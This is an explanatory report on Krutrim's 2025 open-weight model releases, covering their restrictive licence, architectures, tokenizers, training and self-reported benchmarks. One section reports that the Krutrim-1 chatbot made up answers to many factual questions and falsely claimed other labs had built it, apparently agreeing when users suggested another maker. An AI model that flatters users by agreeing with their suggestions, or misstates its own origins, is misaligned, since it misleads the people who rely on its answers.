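# Krutrim's 2025 open model releases: Krutrim-1, Krutrim-2, Chitrarth, Dhwani and BharatBench

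## What did Krutrim release in February 2025, and is it open source?

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company in the Ola group. Its founder, Bhavish Aggarwal, also founded the ride-hailing firm Ola and the electric vehicle maker Ola Electric. Krutrim's first funding round raised $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, making it India's first AI "unicorn" (a private company worth at least $1 billion), according to Caproasia's *India Artificial Intelligence Startup Krutrim Founded by Ola Electric CEO Bhavish Aggarwal*. In early 2025 its plans ranged from data centres and chips to language models and applications. But it paused chip design in a realignment in late 2025 and now concentrates on selling cloud services, according to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026).

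On 4 February 2025, Krutrim released six AI models for download. All of them support Indic languages, which here means the languages of India from any language family, such as Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Odia.

Four of the six are large language models or contain one. A large language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What it learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. "7B" means seven billion parameters. Training usually has two stages. The first produces a base model, which can only continue a text. In the second, developers train the base model on instructions paired with good answers to produce an instruct model, which people can chat with. A model has open weights if its developer lets people download the parameters, regardless of what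 the licence allows them to do next.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A few-shot test includes a handful of worked examples in the prompt (five in a "5-shot" test), while a zero-shot test includes none.

### The announcement

In its press release, Krutrim presented the models as the first output of a new research arm, Krutrim AI Lab. It announced a $230 million investment, part equity and part debt, with a commitment of $1.2 billion by the following year. It also promised a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips by March 2025 and India's largest supercomputer by the end of that year. Aggarwal admitted that "we are behind global benchmarks" but pointed to a year of good progress. He wrote on X that Krutrim was "releasing our work to the open source community" along with a set of technical reports (IndianStartupNews, 2025).

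Fifteen days before Krutrim's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, and R1 had dominated technology news since. Shinde (2025), in *Aggarwal injects ₹2K cr into Krutrim, open-sources its AI*, described Krutrim's move as following DeepSeek's. Firstpost headlined its report *Ola's Krutrim AI launches 'open-source' model to take on DeepSeek* (2025), with "open-source" in quotation marks. DeepSeek's example may well have influenced the decision to publish, but it can hardly explain why Krutrim built the models, since the company began training the newest of them in December 2024 and had most of the others by the middle of that year.

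### The six models

| Model | Purpose | Size | Built on | First built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-1 | Text in English and Indic languages | 7B | Trained from scratch | Late 2023; launched January 2024 |
| Vyakyarth | Sentence embeddings for search | 278 million | stsb-xlm-r-multilingual | February 2024 |
| Chitrarth | Understanding images and documents | 7B language model plus vision parts | Krutrim-1 | April 2024 |
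| Dhwani | Speech translation | 7B language model plus audio parts | Krutrim-1, Whisper, BEATs | July 2024 |
| Krutrim Translate | Text translation | – | IndicTrans2 | Probably 2024 |
| Krutrim-2 | Text in English and Indic languages | 12B | Mistral NeMo architecture | December 2024 to January 2025 |

Most of these dates come from a timeline on the lab's website, Krutrim AI Labs' *India's Frontier AI Research Lab*. The timeline has no entry for Krutrim Translate, but an October 2024 entry lists Bhashik, a package of speech and translation models that may have included it. The two language models also have model cards, which are documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Krutrim (2024) dates the training of Krutrim-1 to October and November 2023. The Krutrim-2 card gives the training dates in the table, but it also gives a release date of 31 January 2024, eleven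 months before training began, which is presumably a mistake for 2025.

The press release's description of six "new" models clearly fits only one of them. Krutrim-1, Vyakyarth, Chitrarth and Dhwani already existed when Krutrim opened them in February 2025, and Krutrim-1 was more than a year old. Its age also matters for Chitrarth and Dhwani because both use Krutrim-1 as their backbone, the language model inside the larger system, as Krutrim AI Labs' *Krutrim LLM 1* confirms. In the technical post on Krutrim-2, Krutrim conceded that the first model "left a lot to be desired for its users" and that the model sometimes claimed other AI labs had built it.

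The two smaller models are adaptations of other groups' work. Vyakyarth (the press release has "Vyakhyarth") is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search engine can match them. Krutrim AI Labs' *Vyakyarth* says the model was built from an existing multilingual model, stsb-xlm-r-multilingual. The figure of 278 million parameters is the one PromptLayer's *stsb-xlm-r-multilingual* gives for that earlier model. It is consistent with the size of Krutrim AI Labs' repository, 1.13 gigabytes, since 278 million parameters at four bytes each take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Krutrim AI Labs' *Krutrim Translate* describes the translation model as an extension of IndicTrans2, an earlier Indian translation system, from passages of 256 tokens to passages of 4,096.

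### What people could download

Krutrim released only the instruct model of Krutrim-2. The model card's release history lists both a base model and an instruct model but links only to the instruct model. The same is true of Krutrim-1. This appears to have been deliberate, since Krutrim said in its technical post that it would release "the post-trained versions of the model" and did not mention the base. Outside developers who want to train the model extensively on a new language or specialist field would usually prefer the base model, because Krutrim has already trained its own choices of tone, safety behaviour and answer format into the instruct model.

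Ten months after the upload, the repository for Krutrim AI Labs' *Krutrim-2-instruct* contained 49 gigabytes of instruct weights, the tokenizer, some configuration files, a model card and a licence. It had no base weights, training data or training code. The companion GitHub page had a script for running the model in batches but no training instructions. Krutrim listed the types of training data (web pages, code, mathematics, books, Indic text and synthetic text) without naming datasets or giving proportions. Nobody could use this material to rebuild Krutrim-2 or check whether its training data included benchmark questions.

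Krutrim's one real data contribution was IndicST, a speech translation corpus that its website lists among its open releases. Access to the models varied. To download *Dhwani*, the speech model, users must first log in, accept conditions and share contact details.

### The licence

Krutrim licenses both language models and Krutrim Translate under its own Krutrim Community License Agreement, version 1.0. The metadata of Krutrim AI Labs' *Krutrim-2* lists the licence as "other" instead of naming a standard one.

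Clause 2 of Krutrim's licence grants worldwide but non-transferable and revocable rights to use the model for "permitted purposes" such as research, academic and personal projects. Krutrim sets out no grounds or notice period for revoking these rights. Under clause 17, any breach also ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model and destroy every copy.

Clause 1 of the license defines "Commercial Use" as use for commercial advantage or payment where more than one million of the licensee's monthly active users use the software. Under clause 3, Commercial Use requires a separate agreement, which Krutrim may refuse at its sole discretion.

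Clause 4 forbids many uses. Most are predictable (crime, harassment, weapons, fraud, malware), but it also forbids all military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, heavy machinery and "transportation technologies". The restriction on transportation is surprising because Krutrim's sister companies run taxis and make electric vehicles.

Clause 5 prohibits anyone from using the models, directly or indirectly, for products or services that compete with Krutrim's "core offerings", a phrase it does not define. In the February press release, the company described its business as computing infrastructure, cloud services, foundation models and applications, which together cover a good part of the Indian AI industry. The clause has no user threshold and covers internal development, so a two-person startup using the models to develop a rival Hindi chatbot would be in breach even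 before it had any customers.

The remaining obligations are lighter. Anyone who modifies a model must record the date, nature and author of the changes (clause 6). Anyone who distributes it must include the licence (clause 7) and credit Krutrim prominently, including in user interfaces (clause 10). Clause 8 withholds all patent rights, so even users who follow every rule have no assurance that Krutrim won't assert its own patents against them. Under clause 16, Krutrim may ask for usage logs and conduct audits with reasonable notice. Disputes go to arbitration in Bangalore.

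These clauses are hard to reconcile. For example, a company with 50,000 users that wants to sell a Tamil tutoring app based on Krutrim-2 is far below the threshold of one million users, so its app is not Commercial Use under clause 1 and needs no separate agreement. Clause 12 supports that reading, since it treats research that someone later exploits for profit as commercial only above the same threshold. But clauses 2 and 6 allow modification only for research and personal purposes, which would rule out fine-tuning the model for Tamil lessons. Clause 7 also prohibits integrating the model into proprietary products or bundling it with paid services, regardless of user numbers. The cautious reading is that the app needs Krutrim's permission, because the list of permitted uses doesn't cover small businesses, and the threshold would then have almost no effect.

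Krutrim's licence is probably confusing because it borrows from Meta's licence for Llama 2, which uses nearly the same words to require companies above a certain number of monthly users (700 million in Meta's case) to ask for permission. But Meta's licence lets everyone below that threshold use and modify the model commercially. Krutrim seems to have copied the permission requirement into what is otherwise a research licence.

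Redistribution has a similar problem. Krutrim encourages users to share copies in open-source repositories (clause 7) but forbids them from passing on any rights to third parties (clause 14). Presumably recipients get a licence directly from Krutrim, but no clause provides for that.

The licence also exists in two texts with the same name and version number, 1.0. The one Krutrim placed with Krutrim Translate is shorter, and some of the cuts change the meaning. Its ban on competition is no longer limited to "core offerings". Its clause on commercial exploitation of research counts this as Commercial Use without any threshold, although the definition at the top of the document still has the one-million threshold. A lawyer advising the tutoring company would have to find out which text applied.

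### Open source or open weights

Software is usually judged to be open source by the Open Source Definition, ten criteria for licences maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. A licence must let people sell and give away copies, modify the work and distribute the result on the same terms. It may not exclude any person, group or field of activity, including business, and its rights must apply to everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement. Krutrim's licence fails nearly all of these requirements, and its ban on competitors would disqualify it on its own. In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which requires the parameters, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on open terms. Of these, Krutrim released the parameters for Krutrim-2, but under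 terms that do not qualify.

"Open weights" is therefore the accurate description. A university group working on Odia can still download Krutrim-2, run it on its own machines without sending data to anyone, fine-tune it, publish the results and share the modified model with other researchers, free of charge. The licence is mostly consistent with Aggarwal's talk of building an Indian AI ecosystem with academia, but not with startups, which the press release also addressed.

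Mistral NeMo, the 12B model whose architecture Krutrim used, has a much less restrictive licence. The French company Mistral AI built it with Nvidia and released the base and instruct weights in July 2024 under Apache 2.0. That licence grants everyone irrevocable copyright permission, along with patent rights that end only for those who sue over patents in the work. It allows commercial use at any scale, provided people keep the notices and mark their changes. It also lets developers put different terms on what they derive from the work, so Krutrim was free to choose narrower ones. The tutoring company could sell an app built on Mistral NeMo without asking permission, but it would be wise to contact Krutrim before selling one built on Krutrim-2.

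## How were Krutrim-1 and Krutrim-2 built, and what did the second model gain?

Krutrim designed Krutrim-1 itself and trained it from scratch. For Krutrim-2, it used Mistral NeMo's design and probably its trained weights, though it has not plainly said so. Krutrim-2 handles Indic languages much better than Mistral NeMo but has lost some general knowledge.

| | Krutrim-1 | Krutrim-2 |
|---|---|---|
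| Parameters | 7B | 12B |
| Layers | 32 | 40 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 4,608 | 5,120 |
| Attention heads | 48 | 32 |
| Sets of keys and values | 8 | 8 |
| Position method | ALiBi | Rotary |
| Context | 4,096 tokens | 128K tokens |
| Vocabulary | 70,400 | 131,072 |
| Training | October to November 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Latest training data | April 2023 | April 2024 |

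### Krutrim-1

Both models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token use information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The more closely a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value it takes in. Each layer has many "heads", which make these comparisons in parallel.

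*Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble et al., 2025) describes two techniques that Krutrim added to this design. One is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Krutrim-1 has 48 heads and 8 sets, so six heads share each set. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and sharing cuts the memory they need to a sixth. For a full 4,096-token context at 16-bit precision, they take up about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 2.4.

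The other device, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), accounts for word order, which attention alone does not. It lowers each match score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, more steeply in some heads than in others. Because the penalty comes from a formula rather than a learned table of positions, it extends to texts longer than those in training.

Krutrim trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, of which "hundreds of billions" were Indic. The sources included web crawls, books, Wikipedia, PubMed and part of the public RedPajama dataset. The model could fail to learn a language properly when nearly all the text in that language was short, as Kallappa and colleagues saw with Hindi, or nearly all of it was long, as they saw with Gujarati.

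Krutrim reports that training Krutrim-1 took 10^23 operations. The total is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. For 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^22, which rounds to the reported figure.

Krutrim-1 is about as good in English as Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. In the paper, it wins 10 of 16 English benchmarks and averages 0.569 against 0.552. Krutrim reports lower scores on the model card, with 9 wins and both models averaging 0.54. Kallappa and colleagues left Mistral 7B and Llama 3 out of the comparison on the grounds that their developers had used far more computing power.

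Some of the paper's Indic comparisons are unreliable. It lists the same GPT-3.5 scores for translation and paraphrase detection in all seven languages, although translation is scored by text similarity and paraphrase detection by accuracy. At least one row is almost certainly a copying error. Krutrim left both rows off the model card.

### Post-training and safety

After the main run, Krutrim continued pretraining on new material to add languages and specialist knowledge. New data can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so Kallappa and colleagues suggest starting with 25% original data and 75% new. Krutrim then tuned the model on instructions for translation, summarisation, coding, conversation and sensitive topics.

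The last stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the training tries to reduce this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy made before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and, with Krutrim's β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.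 With a larger β, the same shift would lower the loss more, so the model would stay closer to the frozen copy.

Krutrim used about 20,000 examples on safety topics and a very low learning rate, 5 × 10^-7. It also had to keep the languages balanced at this stage, or the model's other language skills suffered. It is unclear whether the public download went through DPO, because Krutrim's model card mentions only instruction tuning on the base model.

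Krutrim published no safety benchmark results for either model, including any for harmful answers, resistance to manipulation or bias. Kallappa and colleagues illustrate cultural sensitivity with an example conversation, and their caption calls Krutrim "unbiased", which one example can't establish. Krutrim lists safety among the aims of Krutrim-2's instruction tuning and DPO, but warns that the model may still generate toxic responses. The closest thing to a safety score is Krutrim-2's 0.59 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

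### False answers and the chatbot's origins

The instruction-tuned Krutrim-1 gave false information on about 33% of factual questions. It accepted the error in about 14% of adversarial questions and questions with a false premise.

Krutrim's remedy combined web search with another round of training. The model learned to answer only from the sources supplied, to point out errors or ambiguity in the question, and to decline when the sources held no answer. Human raters then marked its answers to real users' questions as good, bad or refrained. Accuracy, the share marked good, rose from 68.67% in the launch version to 79.13%, while the share marked bad fell from 18.93% to 7.47%. Refusals rose only from 12.4% to 13.4%, so they explain little of the drop in errors. Two unnamed commercial search chatbots scored 80.87% and 77.43% for accuracy on the same questions.

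Those results come from Krutrim's chat application, which includes the search system. The downloadable weights do not include it, so running them alone would probably give a score closer to the 33%.

The chatbot claimed that other AI labs had built it, which Krutrim blamed on machine-written text on the web and a small model's limited capacity to absorb alignment training. Krutrim also mentioned "confirmation bias", presumably meaning that the model agreed when a user suggested another maker. These explanations are plausible, but the training data ended in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, when the web held far less chatbot text than it does now. Other chatbots' answers in the instruction data would produce the same mistake more directly. Krutrim has not described that data in enough detail to rule this out, although the data did include examples that taught the model its own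 identity.

### Which tokenizer does Krutrim-2 use?

*BharatBench* (2025) reports that a custom tokenizer averages 1.82 tokens per Odia word, compared with 16.95 for Mistral NeMo's. The custom tokenizer has 200,000 entries, but neither Krutrim-1 nor Krutrim-2 has a vocabulary of that size.

Krutrim-2 almost certainly uses Mistral NeMo's tokenizer. Both models have vocabularies of 131,072 entries. The tokenizer settings file in Krutrim AI Labs' repository is also unusually large, at 178 kilobytes, which is roughly the space needed to list the special tokens that Mistral NeMo reserves, of which there are about a thousand.

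| Tokenizer | Tokens per Odia word | Tokens for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Krutrim's 200K tokenizer (in neither model) | 1.82 | 910 |
| Krutrim-1 | 4.85 | 2,425 |
| Mistral NeMo, and so Krutrim-2 | 16.95 | 8,475 |

The Krutrim-1 figure comes from *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026), which used different test text and reported 18.18 for Mistral NeMo. Shravan found that the figure is this high because Mistral NeMo's vocabulary contains no Odia entries, so the tokenizer falls back on raw bytes, three for each Odia character. Krutrim-2's 128K context therefore holds about 7,500 words of Odia, compared with more than 60,000 of Hindi. A customer billed by the token would pay over nine times as much for Odia as with the 200K tokenizer.

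The change was an improvement in most other languages. Krutrim-1's tokenizer uses 3.30 tokens per Hindi word and 6.73 per Tamil word, while Mistral NeMo's uses 1.94 and 3.59. Of the 11 Indic languages Shravan tested, Krutrim-1 does better only in Odia and Assamese, even though Krutrim trained its tokenizer specially for Indic languages.

A later experiment at Krutrim suggests why Krutrim-1's tokenizer needs so many tokens per Indic word. Before a tokenizer learns its vocabulary, a fixed rule cuts the training text into chunks, and no token can cross a cut. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) compared the rule from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the one from Llama 4. GPT-2's rule separates Indic vowel signs from the letters they modify, which breaks up most words. It gave 3.47 tokens per Hindi word, 6.53 per Tamil word and 4.44 per Odia word, all close to Krutrim-1's figures.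 Llama 4's rule gave 1.36, 2.07 and 1.65. Krutrim-1's tokenizer was probably trained on text cut in a similar way to GPT-2's.

### Did Krutrim-2 start from Mistral NeMo's weights?

It is unclear whether Krutrim copied only the architecture (the number of layers, heads and so on) and started from random weights, or continued training the model that Mistral AI and Nvidia had already trained. Krutrim says that Krutrim-2 is "built on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture" and that it "pre-trained" the model, which fits either account. But the release notes describe Krutrim-1's base model as "Trained from scratch" and Krutrim-2's as "Trained with MN12B architecture".

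Nvidia's account suggests that Krutrim-2 was built from Mistral NeMo's weights, not just its architecture. Before Nvidia's October 2024 summit in Mumbai, Dhupar wrote in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*, a post on the company's blog, that Krutrim was developing a model "using Mistral NeMo 12B". The post describes Mistral NeMo 12B as a language model, not a design. Nvidia was in a good position to know because it co-developed Mistral NeMo, but this was one line in a promotional post, written before Krutrim-2's training began.

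Krutrim-2's two months of training do not show whether it started from inherited weights, since Krutrim-1 also took two months and was trained from scratch. Krutrim-1 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and scored 0.47 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The same amount of computation would train a 12B model like Krutrim-2 on only about 1.2 trillion tokens, yet Krutrim-2 scored 0.63, not far below Mistral NeMo's 0.68. Krutrim may have had a larger cluster or better data by then, but inherited weights are a simpler explanation.

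The tokenizer is the best evidence that Krutrim-2 started from Mistral NeMo's weights. Krutrim had its own tokenizer, which was far better for Indic languages, and could have used it freely if it were training from random weights. Reusing Mistral NeMo's weights would have given the team a good reason to keep the old tokenizer, because a model learns a separate vector for every entry in its vocabulary.

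Rana and colleagues later showed with a small Llama model that a tokenizer can be replaced. They copied the vectors for tokens that appeared in both the old and new vocabularies, and for each new token they averaged the vectors of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split it. They then trained only the input and output layers, on 40 billion tokens, and average scores stayed almost the same (0.34 before and after in English, 0.58 to 0.57 in Indic languages). Krutrim-2's vocabulary size suggests that its developers did not replace the tokenizer.

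The repository files do little to show whether Krutrim-2 was trained from Mistral NeMo's weights or from random ones. The "mistral" tag would appear on any model with this architecture, and the 49-gigabyte size reflects 12 billion parameters stored at four bytes each. Comparing the two models' weights could settle the question, because they would still be very similar only if Krutrim-2 had started from Mistral NeMo.

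Krutrim-2 is most likely a continuation of Mistral NeMo. Mistral NeMo's licence would allow this, and it would be a sensible use of a limited budget. It would also mean that much of the model's general ability came from Mistral AI and Nvidia.

### What did Krutrim-2 gain?

Mistral NeMo Instruct is therefore the best baseline for judging what Krutrim added. Krutrim tested Mistral NeMo Instruct and the Krutrim models with the same software, but took Llama-3.3-70B's English scores from published results, which sometimes used a different number of worked examples. Krutrim reported all of these scores itself. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers of Indian models normally report their own scores and tend to choose different benchmarks.

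| Benchmark | Mistral NeMo Instruct | Krutrim-2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.62 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| IndicSentiment | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IndicXParaphrase | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
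| IndicXNLI (logical inference) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| IndicQA (question answering) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| CrossSumIN (summarisation) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Flores, into English | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Flores, from English | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| IN22, into English | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| IN22, from English | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The losses are mostly in knowledge and mathematics. Such losses would be expected if Krutrim continued training an existing model on a different mix of data. Krutrim-2's small lead on HellaSwag also disappears in the technical post, where both models were given ten worked examples (0.84 against 0.85). With eight examples, the gap on GSM8K widens to 0.72 against 0.78.

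Krutrim-2 improved most clearly over Krutrim-1 in translation, with the largest gains from English into Indic languages. Flores and IN22 measure translation by overlap with a reference translation. Logical inference in Indic languages barely improved.

The jump on IndicSentiment, which tests whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones, needs more caution. Krutrim now reports a score of 0.65 for Krutrim-1, but Kallappa and colleagues reported scores between 0.94 and 0.97 in each of eight languages. The newer average covers three more languages, but it would still be 0.69 if Krutrim-1 had scored zero in all three, so the test conditions must explain part of the difference. The older test included three worked examples and the newer one included none, so some of Krutrim-2's gain over Mistral NeMo may also come from answering in the expected form without examples.

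IFEval has a similar problem. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On another page, Krutrim gives Krutrim-2 0.56 instead of 0.73 and Krutrim-1 0.16 instead of 0.27, with no figure for Mistral NeMo. Perhaps one page reports the share of instructions followed and the other the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. If Mistral NeMo's 0.46 belongs with the stricter scores, Krutrim-2's gain over it is 0.10, not 0.27.

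### Does it match models five to ten times larger?

Krutrim claims that Krutrim-2 matches or beats models 5 to 10 times its size on Indic tasks, and that its English performance is "equivalent" to theirs. Llama-3.3-70B is almost six times the size of Krutrim-2, so comparing the two tests the claim at the lower end of that size range.

The claim does not hold in English, where Llama leads on every benchmark for which Krutrim lists a score, usually by a wide margin. These benchmarks include MMLU, on which both models were given five examples.

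Krutrim's claim is roughly right for Indic languages. Krutrim-2 leads on four of the nine Indic benchmarks in the table, including both tests of translation from English, and trails by one or two points out of 100 on three more. It is clearly behind on inference and summarisation, although the claim specifically includes summarisation. Llama is also a fairly weak baseline, since Hindi is the only Indic language that Meta officially supports in it.

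Krutrim's own human ratings give a similar result. In *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate Indic training text, Krutrim-2 averaged 3.43 for writing and Llama-3.3 averaged 3.26. They nearly tied in translation, at 3.26 and 3.27. Krutrim-2 led in writing only because of its rating for length. Llama was very slightly ahead on the other four criteria combined, and clearly ahead on grammar and readability (3.62 against 3.18).

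### Why the coding score is misleading

HumanEval tests models on writing short programs, which are run to check that they work. Krutrim lists a score of 0.80 for Krutrim-2, 0.88 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Krutrim-2's score is pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts is correct, whereas the other two are published pass@1 scores, which allow only one attempt.

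Krutrim-2's pass@10 of 0.80 is consistent with a pass@1 anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.80. If every problem were equally hard and each attempt succeeded with probability p, pass@10 would be 1 − (1 − p)^10, which equals 0.80 when p is about 0.15. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the same pass@10 would imply a higher pass@1. At the other extreme, a model that always solved the same 80% of problems and never solved the rest would score 0.80 on both measures.

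The comparison with Mistral NeMo Instruct at least uses ten attempts for both models, but NeMo's score of 0.23 is suspiciously low for a model that solves 74% of GSM8K. The testing software may have failed to extract working code from NeMo's chat-style answers. If so, much of Krutrim-2's apparent gain in coding would come from how the answers were formatted.

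## How do the vision, speech, embedding and translation models work?

Chitrarth and Dhwani extend Krutrim-1. In each, an encoder turns an image or a recording into vectors, an adapter converts them into the kind of vectors Krutrim-1 uses for text, and Krutrim-1 writes the answer. Vyakyarth and Krutrim Translate are separate, much smaller models. Chitrarth and Dhwani probably work less well than Krutrim's scores suggest, because the translation system IndicTrans2 produced much of their training data and probably much of their test data.

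### How Chitrarth handles an image

Suppose someone gives Chitrarth a photograph and asks in Tamil what it shows. The model scales the picture to 384 by 384 pixels and divides it into a grid of 27 by 27 patches. SigLIP, an image encoder that Google trained to match pictures with captions, turns each of these 729 patches into a vector. (The numbers follow from the version of SigLIP listed in Krutrim's *Chitrarth 1*.)

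A projector then converts each patch vector into a vector of 4,608 numbers, the same length as a token vector in Krutrim-1. The model card, *Chitrarth* (Khan, Tarun and Ravi, 2024), describes the projector as a small two-layer network. Krutrim-1 receives the converted vectors along with the tokens of the question and generates its answer one token at a time, as it does for text. The design comes from LLaVA, an open vision model from 2023.

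In the released Chitrarth model, each image probably takes up 729 tokens, or 18% of Krutrim-1's 4,096-token context. Khan, Tarun and colleagues (2025) give both 576 and 729 tokens per image in *Chitrarth*, but 576 fits CLIP, an encoder they tried and rejected.

### Training Chitrarth

In the first stage, the team trained only the projector, using 1.2 million images with captions. By training on caption prediction, the projector learned to produce vectors that Krutrim-1 could already interpret. Half the captions were in English, and IndicTrans2 translated the other half into ten Indic languages in equal shares. The team chose IndicTrans2 after a small in-house comparison with services such as Google Translate and ChatGPT, in which it had win rates of 93% for Bengali and 80% for Marathi.

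In the second stage, the team trained Krutrim-1 together with the projector and still left SigLIP unchanged. They used about 880,000 examples in English and about 88,000 in each Indic language. Most were questions and conversations about images from existing English datasets, or translations of these. The team also added pictures of Indian public figures, monuments, art and food.

The two stages took 8 and 18 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, a total of 208 chip-hours. At rental prices of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost less than $1,000, not counting earlier experiments or the training of Krutrim-1. A university group could afford to repeat it with a better language model.

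Khan and colleagues also found that using SigLIP instead of CLIP added 11 points on TextVQA, which tests whether a model can read text in pictures, and 13 on LLaVA-Bench, which has open-ended questions about everyday images. Part of the gain may come from higher resolution, since the CLIP version took images only 336 pixels wide and small text is the first detail to become unreadable at low resolution.

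Training on more languages improved the model's multilingual abilities but lowered its English scores. The cause of the drop is unclear. A 7B model may have too little capacity for all the languages, but the team also kept the number of captions in the first stage fixed, so each added language replaced some English data.

### How good is Chitrarth?

POPE tests models with yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, so random guessing scores about 50. Khan and colleagues report that Chitrarth scored 87.6 in English, between 78.7 and 85.5 in nine Indic languages, and only 55.6 in Assamese. The model can evidently use Assamese, because its LLaVA-Bench score was higher in Assamese than in any other Indic language except Odia. A bad translation of the POPE questions, or a scoring program that missed the Assamese words for yes and no, could explain the low score.

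*BharatBench*, which Krutrim also published in February 2025, gives different POPE scores. Hindi scores 68 instead of 78.7, seven other languages score 9 to 12 points lower, and Assamese scores 14 points higher. Khan, Tarun and colleagues had already reported the 78.7 for Hindi in the version of *Chitrarth* they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The model probably did not change, because its Indic scores on the other two tests are the same in both documents. Krutrim must have changed the POPE questions or the scoring, and it has not explained how.

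The later document also compares Chitrarth with Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision. In the last three columns below, Chitrarth's score comes first and Llama's second. MM-Vet tests combinations of skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic.

| Language | POPE, 2024 figures | POPE, 2025 figures | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 88 / 88 | 68 / 88 | 39 / 39 |
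| Hindi | 79 | 68 / 75 | 52 / 64 | 39 / 45 |
| Bengali | 83 | 72 / 63 | 54 / 54 | 33 / 36 |
| Marathi | 79 | 69 / 64 | 53 / 52 | 41 / 33 |
| Gujarati | 85 | 74 / 66 | 56 / 54 | 39 / 31 |
| Tamil | 83 | 73 / 61 | 58 / 50 | 34 / 30 |
| Telugu | 80 | 71 / 55 | 55 / 52 | 44 / 36 |
| Kannada | 86 | 74 / 65 | 58 / 48 | 46 / 39 |
| Malayalam | 85 | 73 / 54 | 56 / 55 | 25 / 20 |
| Assamese | 56 | 70 / 72 | 59 / 48 | 37 / 30 |
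| Sanskrit | – | 45 / 34 | 59 / 45 | 41 / 34 |

Chitrarth beats Llama in 24 of the 30 Indic comparisons, which is impressive for the smaller model. But Llama wins all three tests in Hindi, the most widely spoken Indic language and the only one Meta officially supports. Chitrarth's older Hindi score on POPE is higher than Llama's 75, but it comes from an older test for which Krutrim has not published a Llama score. Both models score below chance on POPE in Sanskrit, so the Sanskrit version is probably faulty.

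Chitrarth also had an advantage in these tests because IndicTrans2 translated both the test questions and much of Chitrarth's training data. Chitrarth had therefore been trained on IndicTrans2's phrasing, and Llama presumably had not. A smaller captioning test avoids this problem because Krutrim's language experts wrote the questions and answers, using pictures from Indian newspaper sites. Chitrarth leads on that test in seven of nine languages including English, ties in Hindi and loses in Malayalam (0.66 to 0.72). Its lead therefore seems real, although Krutrim does not name the measure behind these scores.

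There is much less evidence that Chitrarth understands Indian culture. Khan and colleagues show two pictures, one of the former prime minister Indira Gandhi and one of a historical artwork, for which they judged Chitrarth's answers better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models not to identify people from their faces, so GPT-4o's answer to the first picture may reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge. Khan and colleagues also warn that machine-translated training data may introduce biases and misrepresent cultural symbols and gestures, a problem they left for future work.

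### How Dhwani translates speech

Dhwani translates speech into text between English and eight Indic languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Speech translation usually uses one system to transcribe the speech and another to translate the transcript, so transcription errors carry into the translation. Krutrim says in *Dhwani-1* that its model avoids this because the language model works on the speech directly. Krutrim released only the translation abilities, although it describes Dhwani as a general speech model.

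Dhwani's design comes from SALMONN, an earlier speech model, with Krutrim-1 replacing the original language model. Its two encoders are the one from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and BEATs, which handles music and environmental sounds. An adapter called a "window-level Q-Former" cuts their output into short windows of equal length and summarises each window as a fixed number of vectors for Krutrim-1. Longer recordings therefore produce more vectors, which follow the order of the speech.

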